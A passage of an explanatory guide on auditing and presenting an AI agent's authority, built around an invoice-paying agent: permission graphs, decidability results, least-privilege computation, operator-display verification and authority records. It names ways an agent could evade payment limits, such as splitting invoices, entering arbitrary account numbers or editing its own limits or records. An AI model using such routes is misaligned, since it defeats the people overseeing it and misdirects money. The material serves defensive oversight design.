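where F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Two resources that share only the company as a whole (D = 0) are at least 1/2 apart. Two within the finance department (D = 1) are between 1/8 and 1/4 apart. With a threshold of 0.3, the graph would therefore leave out one finance agent that edits bank details and another that pays from the same file. Parisel leaves such local links to ordinary access controls, which is reasonable when someone is looking for surprises between departments. An audit of a single agent should keep every arrow.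 Parisel's paper works through an illustrative organisation, so its value in a real one remains to be seen.

### Closing two gaps in the invoice agent's limits

The graph makes it easier to see which limits are missing. Suppose a supplier sends a bill for €6,000. The agent should ask the clerk, but it could also make three payments of €2,000, each within the limit. It might do this without any bad intent, for example after learning that smaller payments go through faster. A limit on each payment does not limit their sum. Even at 40 payments a day, the agent could send

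40 × €2,000 = €80,000

without approval, and nothing in the inventory stops it at 40.

The company could have the payment service add up all payments against the same invoice and require approval once they exceed €2,000. The first payment would go through and the second would stop. But the agent edits the ledger, and could enter the bill as three invoices. A weekly limit for each supplier would catch that, but it would create more approval requests for suppliers who send many small bills, and the agent could still pay €2,000 in each of three successive weeks. A daily limit on the agent's total payments, say €30,000, would limit the damage from any method the other rules miss. The payment service has to keep these totals itself, because the agent could change them if they came from the ledger.

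The second gap is the agent's right to edit bank details, and the cleanest fix is to remove that right. The agent can still draft a change, and a person can confirm it by calling a phone number the company had on file before the letter came. The payment tool also has to accept a reference to the supplier's record instead of an account number, because otherwise the model could bypass the protected file by entering any account number in a payment request.

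| Gap | Added limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several payments for one invoice | Total per invoice | The agent records one bill as several invoices |
| Several invoices for one bill | Weekly total per supplier | The agent spreads payments over several weeks |
| Any other way of splitting payments | Daily total for the agent | Wrong payments below the daily total |
| Agent edits bank details | No write access; a person confirms changes | The person confirms a false change |
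| Details change after the clerk approves | Approval valid for one account number only | The clerk approves a wrong account number |

The auditor should redraw the graph after each change, because a new limit can depend on something the agent controls, as the invoice total did. All these limits also assume that the software enforcing them works, but a permission list shows only the intended limits, not flaws in their enforcement. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* therefore calls an abstract model "safe" but reserves "secure" for a real system that also implements the model correctly.

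### What an algorithm can decide

The invoice agent's graph has a few arrows, and none of the agent's actions changes anyone's permissions. In many real systems, users and programs can create accounts and pass on rights, so the graph can change. An auditor of such a system would want to know whether the agent could ever obtain a right it does not have today.

The classic answer comes from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which models a protection system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, makes a series of changes, such as entering a right in a cell or creating a row. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can enter a particular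 right in a cell that did not already contain it.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every protection system and every starting table. To prove it, they built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row of the table stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and rights stand for the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict every leak. There is even a single protection system for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

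Despite the theorem, an auditor can still prove that a particular system is safe, and algorithms exist for whole classes of systems. Harrison and colleagues give one for systems in which each command makes only a single change. The question is also decidable if commands cannot create new users or resources, although the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often misunderstand the theorem to mean that the calculation is never possible.

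The best-known tractable model is take-grant, which researchers published in the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, and allows only four ways to change it:

- *Take*: someone with a "take" right over another party acquires a right which that party holds.
- *Grant*: someone with a "grant" right over another party passes on a right of their own.
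- *Create*: someone makes a new user or resource and receives rights over it.
- *Remove*: someone gives up a right.

With these rules, an algorithm can decide whether one party could ever obtain a given right over a resource, in time proportional to the size of the graph. As Bishop explains, the algorithm checks whether someone already has the right and whether a suitable chain of take and grant arrows leads from that holder to the party. The question remains decidable even if the number of new users and resources is unlimited.

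An agent's take rights may not look like permissions. If the invoice agent can read a folder where an administrator has saved a password, it can in effect take any right the administrator's account holds. Information can also move without any transfer of rights. Bishop has a separate set of rules for this, and one covers a party that writes to a resource another party reads, which is how the agent's edits to the supplier file reach the payment service.

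The 1976 theorem rules out a universal tool that takes any company's access rules and always gives a correct yes or no, but an auditor can still check the invoice agent. The auditor can record the current permissions and trace the paths, which is quick if the agent cannot change permissions. If it can create accounts or pass on rights, the company can restrict those operations until the question becomes decidable, or treat every "maybe" as a yes. Harrison and colleagues also advise removing trusted parties before running the test, because otherwise the test will always find that a right can leak, since the finance manager could hand it over.

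### Computing the least privilege a task needs

An operator who knows what an agent can do may still not know how much of that the agent needs. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task requires, but agents often have more. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 published "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, take actions beyond the user's task. Agents can also pick a more powerful tool than they need. In a test with 544 scenarios, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time.

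MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates the smallest set of permissions for a task. The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each operation and gives every scope a cost, equal to the number of operations it allows. It then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if the agent receives scope v and 0 if not

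Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can let the agent do more than picking scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan needs two operations. Scope A covers the first and allows 2 operations, scope B covers the second and allows 3, and scope C covers both and allows 4. Choosing separately gives A and B, for a total of 5 allowed operations, while C alone allows 4. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent does not yet have, and blocks every call outside the approved scopes. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

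Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1–6% to the time a task took. They also gave the same plans to language models and asked for the least set of permissions. Commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models only 20–34%. MiniScope was almost certain to do better in this comparison, because the models were judged by its own definition of the least set.

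Zhu and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors to other services requested more permissions than their listed functions needed, and found six cases where they did. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although the product described the connector as read-only. A user who relied on that description would have been wrong about the agent's authority from the start.

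MiniScope would not have caught the split invoice. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prevent misuse within a scope the user has approved, and three payments of €2,000 use the same scope as one. Progent, as *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes it, checks every call against rules about the tool and its inputs. Such a rule could refuse a payment of €2,001, but it would need a running total to catch the second payment of €2,000. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for user-controlled agent permissions, including MiniScope, and found none that proved its enforcement correct.

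There is also a problem with the idea of a single smallest set. Xu compared sets of permissions by the operations they allow, counting one as smaller only if the other allows everything it does and more. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks built from Microsoft's permission tables, and 3.2% of those built from Google's, at least two sets were minimal and neither was smaller than the other. To read the basic details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two scopes:

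| Scope | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|
| BigQuery access | 286 | 144 |
| Read-only access to Google's cloud platform | 565 | 61 |

MiniScope's cost rule would favour the first, but a company more worried about unwanted changes than exposed data might prefer the second. By Xu's count, the "read-only" scope still allows 61 operations that change something. Xu built the tasks from the companies' own tables, so the percentages do not show how often agents face this choice in practice.

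A model asked to choose an agent's permissions may still choose a riskier set than necessary. Xu gave six recent models lists of sufficient permission sets, some larger than necessary, and told them to grant as little additional authority as possible. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu also scored each set on four measures of risk: the operations it allowed, the changes it allowed, the services it reached and whether it included administrative functions. In 22.1% of decisions, the list included another set that was no riskier than the chosen one on any measure and less risky on at least one.

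Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the invoice agent, that is the finance manager, who might have to choose between a token that can read every department's ledger and one that can read and edit a single ledger. The first exposes more information and the second allows more damage. The manager has to judge which risk should concern the company more, since this can't be calculated.

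## Deciding what the operator must be shown

A complete inventory of the operations the agent's token allows would be little use to the clerk during a working day, because most of them are irrelevant to the clerk's decisions. But leaving out the wrong item can create false beliefs like the one about the €500 limit. The designer has to find the smallest display that still lets the clerk predict what the agent may do next.

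### Questions the display should answer

Operators of most agents need answers to the same seven questions. The table gives illustrative answers for the invoice agent, assuming the company has stopped it from editing bank details and limited its payments to €30,000 a day.

| Question | Answer for the clerk |
|---|---|
| What can the agent change now? | Ledger entries and the company's bank balance, but not suppliers' bank details |
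| What will it do without asking? | Edit the ledger; pay up to €2,000 per invoice and €30,000 a day |
| Who or what reviews the rest? | The clerk approves larger payments |
| On whose behalf does it act? | The finance manager's |
| What has just changed? | The finance manager added the daily limit on Monday at 09:10 |
| When does its authority end? | No end date set |
| How can someone withdraw it? | The clerk can pause payments; only the finance manager can cancel the token |

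The answers should distinguish between kinds of action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends separating classes such as read-only inspection, reversible local edits, messages to outsiders, financial transactions and actions that are hard to reverse. Each class should have its own required permission, checkpoint and recovery route. The paper also advises naming the people an action affects, since access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting.

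A notice that something has changed is most useful if the operator also knows what could change next. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), a display should show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, and the conditions under which it will leave it. For example, if the agent's daily total resets at midnight, a clerk who sees it stop paying at 4 p.m. needs to know that it will start again on its own. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also wanted to be able to work out later what had happened, so the notice should include a time and a name.

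"No end date set" is a true answer, though it may look like a gap in the display, and showing it may prompt someone to set a date.

The operator must be shown a control that works for withdrawing the agent's authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies a distinct kind of failure in which a person recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent but does not regain control. Yue's attempt to stop OpenClaw from her phone failed in this way. The clerk should know that the pause button stops new payments but cannot recall money the bank has already sent. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined gave users continuing control over permissions they had already granted, but few of the systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke them.

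### Comparing a display with the machine

Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, of NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a method for checking whether a display contains enough information. It covers what the operator must know and when, but not colours or layout. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, describe four elements:

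- The *machine* is a finite set of states, with transitions between them. An event triggers each transition. The user causes some events, such as pressing a button, and others happen automatically.
- The *task specification* sorts the machine's states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart, both now and after the next event.
- The *interface* determines which events the user can observe. It may show an event individually, show only that one of a group of events has happened, or hide it.
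- The *user model* is what manuals and training teach the user about the machine. It is also a state machine, usually a much smaller one.

*Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, by Degani and Heymann, uses a real autopilot to show that both the interface and the user model can be inadequate. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet. At 7,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switches to Capture mode, in which it gradually levels off. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend. If the pilot enters 8,000 feet as the new altitude, the aircraft descends and levels off there, but if the pilot enters 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing.

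The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which Capture began. The manual did not mention this condition. Even pilots who had been taught it could not have applied it, because the display did not retain the altitude at which Capture began. One crew using this autopilot reported reaching 28,500 feet after a controller had cleared them to descend to 24,000.

To check a design, an analyst runs the machine and the user model together from their starting states. When the machine makes a transition that the interface shows, the user model makes the matching one. If the interface hides the transition, the user model stays in its current state. The analyst records every pair of states the two can reach and looks for three faults.

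| Fault | Definition | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The user model indicates one class of the task specification while the machine is in another | The clerk believes that payments are waiting for approval, but the agent is sending them |
| Blocking state | The machine can make a visible transition that the user model does not contain | A "daily total reached" notice appears, and nothing in the clerk's training covers it |
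| Augmenting state | The user model contains a command that the machine will not carry out | The clerk's guide describes a "recall payment" button that has no effect once the bank has the payment |

Heymann and Degani's report tests for error and blocking states. In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) set a condition that also excludes augmenting states. They distinguish commands, which the user controls, from observations, which are events the user can only watch. At every point, the commands in the user model must be exactly those available on the machine. The user model must include every observation the machine can produce, but may include extra ones. This asymmetry makes sense for the clerk because expecting a notice that never comes does little harm, while relying on a recall button that does nothing could do a lot.

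### Finding the smallest correct display

Heymann and Degani say that an interface must be correct, meaning that the user can perform the specified tasks with the information provided. It should also be as succinct as possible, with few states and events to track. A full description of the machine would be correct but too complicated for anyone to use.

An example from *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) shows how the two criteria work together. A machine has four states and three buttons, and its user must never let it enter state 4. One button is always safe to press, but whether the other two are safe depends on the current state, so a display that only indicates "not in state 4" is inadequate. A display that distinguishes state 1 from states 2 and 3 is enough, because the user does not need to know which of those two states the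 machine is in.

Guessing what a display must show is unreliable for larger machines. Heymann and Degani's main example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, divided among three speeds. The driver needs to know the current speed and which speed will come next. A display with one label for each speed fails because pushing the lever up from low can lead to medium or high, depending on the internal state. An obvious fix, splitting "low" into two labels, also fails because after one automatic shift and one push of the lever, the driver expects high speed when the transmission is in medium.

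Their algorithm avoids trial and error:

1. List every pair of machine states. Mark a pair as incompatible if its two states belong to different classes of the task specification.
2. For each remaining pair, take every event that can occur in both states and find the two states it leads to. If those two are incompatible, mark the original pair as incompatible as well.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks no new pairs. The user does not need to tell the states in any remaining pair apart.
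4. Combine the compatible pairs into the largest possible sets in which every state is compatible with every other. Choose enough of these sets to include every machine state, with no set to spare. Each chosen set becomes one state of the display.
5. Add the transitions. If an event leads from the states in one set to states in another, draw an arrow between the corresponding display states.
6. Hide any event that never changes the display state, and give a shared label to events whose effects are always the same.

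Most of the algorithm's value comes from step 2. Two states can look the same to the user now but different after the next event. Repeating the step finds such differences however many events away they are. For the transmission, the algorithm produces five display states, three of them for low speed.

There may be several smallest displays, and the designer then has to choose one. A smallest display may also be hard to understand. In another of Heymann and Degani's examples, the algorithm reduces a machine's nine states to five, and one of the nine belongs to two of the five. They acknowledge that such displays are not necessarily intuitive.

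Combéfis and Pecheur tried a related algorithm on a model of a household air conditioner, based on its user manual. It reduced the model from 154 states and 885 transitions to 27 states and 150 transitions. The smaller model left out fan speed but kept the temperature setting, because the "up" and "down" buttons were not available at every temperature and the user had to know when they were. If the buttons were treated as always available but sometimes without effect, an even smaller model was enough.

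Both algorithms assume that people know the user model and follow what the interface shows. The simulator studies of airline pilots give reason to doubt this. Combéfis and Pecheur leave the case of users with imperfect memory to future work. A display that fails the test lacks information that even a perfect operator would need, but one that passes may still confuse real people.

### One label for two payment modes

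Suppose the clerk's screen offers three modes for payments of up to €2,000. Larger payments always need the clerk's approval. In the first mode, the clerk approves each payment. In the second, an automatic reviewer allows or refuses each one. The reviewer is a model that decides whether an agent's action may run without a person being asked. If its main model goes offline, a backup model takes over. In the third mode, the agent pays without approval from either the clerk or the reviewer. A single button switches from each mode to the next, and from the third back to the first.

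This machine has four states, because the reviewer's two models count separately:

| State | Who decides on the payment | State after the clerk presses the button | Automatic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The clerk | R1 | None |
| R1 | The reviewer's main model | L | To R2 if the main model goes offline |
| R2 | The reviewer's backup model | L | To R1 when the main model returns |
| L | The agent alone | P | None |

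At a minimum, the clerk needs to know whether the next payment will wait for a person. The task specification therefore has two classes, one containing P and the other containing R1, R2 and L.

Now suppose a designer labels P, R1 and R2 "approval on" and L "approval off". According to the clerk's guide, each payment waits for the clerk when approval is on. This is true in P, where the machine starts. When the clerk presses the button once, the machine moves to R1, where the reviewer can let a payment through. This is an error state, because the label is still "approval on" and the clerk still expects the next payment to wait.

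Changing the guide to "a person or an automatic reviewer approves each payment" would make it true, but the clerk still could not tell from the label whether the next payment would wait for a person. The button would also be unpredictable, because pressing it while the label is "approval on" would sometimes turn approval off and sometimes appear to do nothing.

To find the least display that passes, the algorithm compares all six pairs of states:

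| Pair | Same class? | States after one press of the button | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and R1 | No | Not needed | Separate |
| P and R2 | No | Not needed | Separate |
| P and L | No | Not needed | Separate |
| R1 and R2 | Yes | L and L | Can share a label |
| R1 and L | Yes | L and P | Separate |
| R2 and L | Yes | L and P | Separate |

The smallest correct display therefore has three labels, such as "You approve each payment", "Automatic reviewer decides" and "Agent pays alone up to €2,000". It can omit the reviewer's switches between its two models, because they never change the label. Running the machine with a guide based on these labels produces no error, blocking or augmenting states.

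Payments can go out without a person in R1, R2 and L, but the reviewer's states, R1 and R2, need a different label from L because of what the button does. From R1, one press leads to a mode in which the agent still pays without a person, while from L it leads to one in which every payment waits. Changing the controls can simplify a display more than rewording it. If the designer replaced the button with three buttons, one for each mode, each would have the same result wherever the clerk pressed it. R1, R2 and L could then share the label "Payments can go out without you", and the display would need only two labels.

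With two labels, the display would still not show who or what reviews the payments, which is one of the clerk's seven questions. A clerk who trusts the reviewer might check fewer payments when they are reviewed than when the agent pays alone. If so, the task specification should put the reviewer's states and L in different classes, and the display needs three labels whichever buttons it has. If the backup model misses many more errors than the main one, the clerk may need a fourth label. People have to specify the task before the algorithm can find the smallest display for it.

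### Modelling the permissions and not the language model

A language-model agent is not a finite state machine. The same invoice might lead the model to request a payment today and ask a question tomorrow. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, describes such agents' range of actions as broader and harder to anticipate than that of cockpit automation. The method would be useless here if it required a complete state machine for the model's behaviour.

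*ActGov* (2026) separates the language model, which proposes actions, from the software that decides whether they may run. At each step, the model proposes a tool call, possibly because of an error or a malicious instruction on a web page. The system reduces the relevant facts about the call and the earlier steps to one of a finite set of possible records. A fixed function compares the record with the policy and returns "allow" or "deny". The paper can therefore model the protected agent as a finite state machine, even though nobody can predict what the language model will propose.

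The four payment states work in the same way and apply whatever the model tries to do. In state P, every payment waits for the clerk, whether the model requests one or fifty. This is true only if the payment service enforces the mode. If the mode is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent could still make payments that the diagram rules out.

Software can sometimes prove what such a permission layer will prevent. In *Tether* (2026), the user supplies a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state, such as one where a €5,000 payment has gone out without approval. The system tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can lead from the starting state to the bad one. A language model helps write the proof, but the proof checker Lean verifies it. The system can also search, within a set limit, for a sequence that reaches the bad state.

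*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) similarly leaves the language model unverified and treats it as an adversary that might do anything. The paper predicts that formal proof will be worth the effort only for the few skills with high-impact capabilities, such as payment.

Proofs about a model's own choices are much more limited. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) asks a model for its action in every state it can reach, then maps the results and checks them for violations. The result is exact, but the environment must be small enough to represent formally, with a finite number of actions in each state. The model must also choose from the current state alone, and the researchers fixed the random seeds so that it always gave the same answer in a given state. The invoice agent reads free text and carries information from one step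 to the next, so this method would not cover it.

The display should word enforced limits differently from instructions. "The agent cannot pay more than €2,000 without your approval" is justified if the payment service enforces the limit. If the company has merely instructed the agent to pay suppliers on the approved list, the display should present this as an instruction. The question "What will it do without asking?" also has to become "What may it do without asking?", because the permission layer determines only what the agent is free to do.

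The clerk also cannot predict the automatic reviewer's decisions, because the reviewer is a model too. Degani and colleagues assume a machine that always responds the same way in a given state. Combéfis and Pecheur allow some uncertainty, as long as it does not affect which commands the user has. Suppose the reviewer has reached a decision that the screen does not yet show. If the clerk has the same commands whatever the decision, the uncertainty is harmless, because the clerk can wait for the result. But if a "cancel" button works only for payments that the reviewer has allowed, the clerk cannot know whether it will work, and the design fails.

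### When the actions cannot all be listed

A related objection is that nobody can list everything an agent might do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents turn a user's broad intentions directly into low-level tool calls, with no fixed set of actions in between. The invoice agent is an easy case because all its payments go through one tool, but a coding agent that can run any command could delete a file in too many ways to list.

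The designer can often describe the boundary instead of listing the actions. If a sandbox prevents a coding agent from writing outside one folder, the display can show that the agent may change anything in that folder and nothing elsewhere. The designer doesn't need a list of commands, but the operator learns little about what the agent might do inside the folder. If the software checks individual actions, it can send any action that fits no known class to a person. Both approaches work only if the agent can't bypass the check, so the permission graph has to come before the display.

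Quantities create a similar problem. The invoice agent's daily total can take thousands of values, too many to give each its own state, so the designer can group them into two, "below €30,000" and "limit reached". Once the agent reaches the limit, the clerk must approve its payments until midnight, even though the mode is still "Agent pays alone". The display therefore needs another label, such as "Daily limit reached: you approve payments until midnight". This grouping is too coarse near the limit. With €1,000 left, an €800 payment would go through but a €1,500 payment would not, so the clerk also needs to see the remaining amount. Heymann and Degani leave systems that combine modes with timing or continuous quantities to future research.

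*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcement systems' guarantees depend on the policy being correct, and that existing methods for turning ordinary language into formal rules typically rely on a language model whose output nobody validates. If the finance manager asks for a limit of "€2,000 per supplier per week" and the resulting rule applies to each invoice instead, the payment service will enforce the wrong limit. The manager or the clerk might notice the mistake if the display took its wording from the enforced rule and showed "€2,000 per invoice", but not if it repeated the manager's request.

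## Documenting the agent's authority

A display that takes its wording from the enforced rules shows the clerk which rules apply, but not whether anyone intended them. If the payment limit on the screen changes overnight from €2,000 to €5,000, the finance manager may have raised it to clear a backlog, or somebody may have typed the wrong number. To tell which, the clerk needs something to compare the screen with.

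An authority record is a maintained document stating what an agent may do, what it may decide, who granted this authority and until when. It contains only what somebody with the right to decide has approved, whereas an audit inventory lists every permission the agent has. The inventory had to include the invoice agent's permission to edit bank details, even though the finance manager never decided to grant it. Any difference between the record and the inventory needs an explanation.

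### One row for each class of action

Two actions can share a row of the record only if every entry would be the same for both. The invoice agent uses the same tool to pay €1,900 and €2,100, but the larger payment needs the clerk's approval, so it belongs in a different row.

Here are three illustrative rows for the invoice agent, set out as columns so that they fit on a page.

| Entry | Pay up to €2,000 | Pay more than €2,000 | Change a supplier's bank details |
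|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Payment service, company account | Payment service, company account | Supplier files |
| Limit | €2,000 per invoice; €30,000 a day; approved suppliers only | No upper limit set; approved suppliers only | Drafts only |
| Decision right | Acts alone | Must ask first | May not act |
| Reviewer | Nobody before payment; the clerk checks six a day afterwards | The clerk, before payment | The clerk, who phones the supplier and enters the change |
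| Affected third parties | Suppliers | Suppliers | The supplier, whose money could go elsewhere |
| Reversibility | Only if the recipient returns the money | Only if the recipient returns the money | The clerk can restore the old details, but not money already sent |
| Owner | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Evidence of enforcement | 1 December: the service refused a second payment that took an invoice over €2,000, and a payment that took the day's total over €30,000. Approved suppliers: instruction only | 1 December: the service refused €2,001 without approval. Approved suppliers: instruction only | 1 December: the file system refused a test edit |

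Filling in the rows exposes two weaknesses. The clerk can approve a payment of any size, which the finance manager may never have considered, and only the agent's instructions restrict it to approved suppliers. The manager can now see both weaknesses and decide whether to fix or accept them.

The entry for affected third parties is easy to leave out, because suppliers neither use nor supervise the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a company can have a complete technical trace of an action while the person it affected has not been told about it and has no way to identify it or get it corrected. A supplier whose payment went to the wrong account would be in this position. The company could add a contact address to the entry and put a reference number on every payment the agent makes, so the supplier can quote it.

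The owner is the person who is responsible for the row and can change it. The clerk reviews payments but cannot change the limit or cancel the token, so naming the clerk as owner would make them responsible for something they cannot control. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of an Australian standard for government bodies, calls for a human to be accountable for an agent's behaviour even when the agent makes decisions alone across several steps. It also calls for records that others can review and audit.

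If the record says the agent's authority expires on 31 March, the agent will still pay invoices on 1 April unless the finance manager puts the same expiry date on its token. Cancelling the token on that date would stop all payments, including urgent ones. The company could instead require the clerk's approval for every payment until the manager renews the row in the record. The extra work would give both of them a reason to deal with the renewal promptly.

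### How records become outdated

A record of an agent's authority can become misleading even if the agent's permissions don't change. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a hypothetical example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation grants a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions run under a trusted identity.

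By the day of the attack, the agent's effective authority had grown because other agents were acting on its output, even though a permission list from the day of deployment might still have been accurate. The owner therefore needs to review a row when another program starts using the agent's output, as well as when the agent receives new permissions.

Changes to tools are harder to notice, because a vendor can update a tool without renaming it. Suppose a new version of the payment tool accepts a batch of 20 invoices in one request. The company's test on 1 December covered only single payments, so somebody now has to test whether the payment service applies the same limits within a batch. Recording the tool's version beside each test lets operators see when a test no longer covers the version in use.

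Replacing the model doesn't change the enforced limits, but the limit recorded as "approved suppliers: instruction only" is less secure because it depends on the model following the instruction. The previous model may have done so for months, but that is weak evidence that its replacement will.

The running software can be out of date even when the record and the settings are current. Some systems check a permission once, at start-up, and reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision. If the finance manager withdraws the agent's right to pay at noon, the settings page will show the change immediately, but a program that checked in the morning may keep paying. A test payment through the running agent would reveal the problem.

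### Generating the record from live settings

Software can keep much of the record up to date. For the invoice agent, a script could do the following every night:

1. Read the token's permissions and expiry date from the service that issued it, the tools and their versions from the agent's software, and the limits and approval rules from the payment service.
2. Translate these into the record's entries for resource, limit, decision right and expiry.
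3. Attempt a few payments to a test supplier that the payment service ought to refuse.
4. Compare the results with the version the finance manager approved, and send any differences to the manager and the clerk.

An illustrative report might look like this:

```
PAY UP TO €2,000        Approved 1 Dec    Live 3 Dec, 06:00
Limit per invoice       €2,000            €5,000             DIFFERENT
Limit per day           €30,000           €30,000
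Token expires           31 Mar 2027       no date            DIFFERENT
Payment tool version    4.1               4.2                TEST AGAIN
```

The approved version has to stay separate from the live one. If the script overwrote the record with the current settings, the two would always match, and a mistyped €5,000 would look as though the finance manager had authorised it. The manager can respond to the report by approving the new limit or restoring the old one.

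Frequent comparison shortens the time a mistake can last. A setting change made at a random moment goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average, which is about 45 days with a quarterly review and 12 hours with a nightly one.

The script cannot fill in every entry, so a person has to write and date the rest. No setting records who might suffer from a wrong payment, whether a supplier would return the money, or why the manager chose €2,000. The script also cannot find the indirect effects that an auditor traces in a permission graph. It can copy the agent's written instructions, but it should label them as instructions.

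The agent should not be able to edit the approved record or the script. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to isolate agents, deny them write access to logs, and prevent them from changing their own privileges. An agent that could rewrite the document limiting its authority would raise the same concern.

A nightly comparison covers only the agents that have a record. To find the others, the joint guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not on it. This works poorly when agents use someone else's identity. The invoice agent uses the finance manager's token, and if its sub-agent does too, a check of active accounts will show the finance manager but neither agent. The guidance therefore also recommends giving each agent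 its own identity and keys.

### Documents that already describe agents

Several kinds of document already describe agents, and a company might hope to use one instead of writing its own record. Developers publish system cards, which report a product's tests, risks and safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains "agent cards" on 30 products, compiled from public information.

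Two other documents are mainly for software. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another and exchange tasks, has each agent publish a machine-readable agent card. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, lets developers attach annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would add an outside body's judgement.

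| Document | Who writes it | Information about authority | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Tests and safeguards of the product as released | Outside testers check parts of some cards |
| AI Agent Index card | The index's researchers | Autonomy level, approval requirements, monitoring and stop controls | A second researcher; developers may send corrections |
| A2A agent card | The agent's provider | Tasks the agent offers and credentials that callers need | The protocol requires no check of the claims |
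| MCP tool annotations | The tool's developer | Whether a tool only reads, may destroy data, or reaches outside systems | The protocol requires no check of the claims |
| Autonomy certificate (proposed) | An outside body | The highest autonomy level at which the agent may operate | The same body, through its own tests |

An A2A card helps another program decide whether to send the agent a task. If the invoice agent had one, the card might list "pay an invoice" as a skill and specify how a caller must log in. The standard fields do not cover the €2,000 limit, the clerk's role or the finance manager's grant. A provider can sign the card cryptographically, which lets a reader detect later tampering but does not prove that the description is true.

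MCP's annotations come closer to the record's entries, because they describe individual tools. Four hints indicate whether a tool is read-only, whether it may make destructive changes, whether repeating a call with the same inputs has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with an open set of outside parties. If a tool has no annotations, a program should assume that it can change things, destroy data and reach the outside world. Under the specification, programs also should not base decisions about tool use on annotations from a server they do not trust.

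Even an accurate annotation can mislead an operator. In MCP, a change counts as destructive if it does more than add something. A payment adds a transaction to an account, so a developer could reasonably mark a payment tool as non-destructive. A clerk who saw that label might think a payment was easy to undo. The record needs a separate entry for reversibility, based on what the bank and the supplier would do if asked to reverse a payment.

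A tool's description can also affect the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that poor or misleading descriptions make agents' choice of tools unreliable, and that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. They recommend writing descriptions in a consistent format without persuasive language. If a display copies these descriptions, a misleading one can influence both the agent and the person supervising it.

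Autonomy certificates would be the only one of the five to routinely rely on an outside body's tests. Under the proposal, a developer would give that body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private evaluations and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. Any change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal.

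Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it is at level 5, the most autonomous. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the threshold.

Suppose that 90% of the invoice agent's test invoices are for €2,000 or less and the threshold is 80%. The agent would pass at level 5 by paying those invoices unaided, even though it asks before every larger payment. An evaluator could avoid this by testing large payments as a separate task, but the certificate would still contain a level rather than the limits that apply in one company's accounts department.

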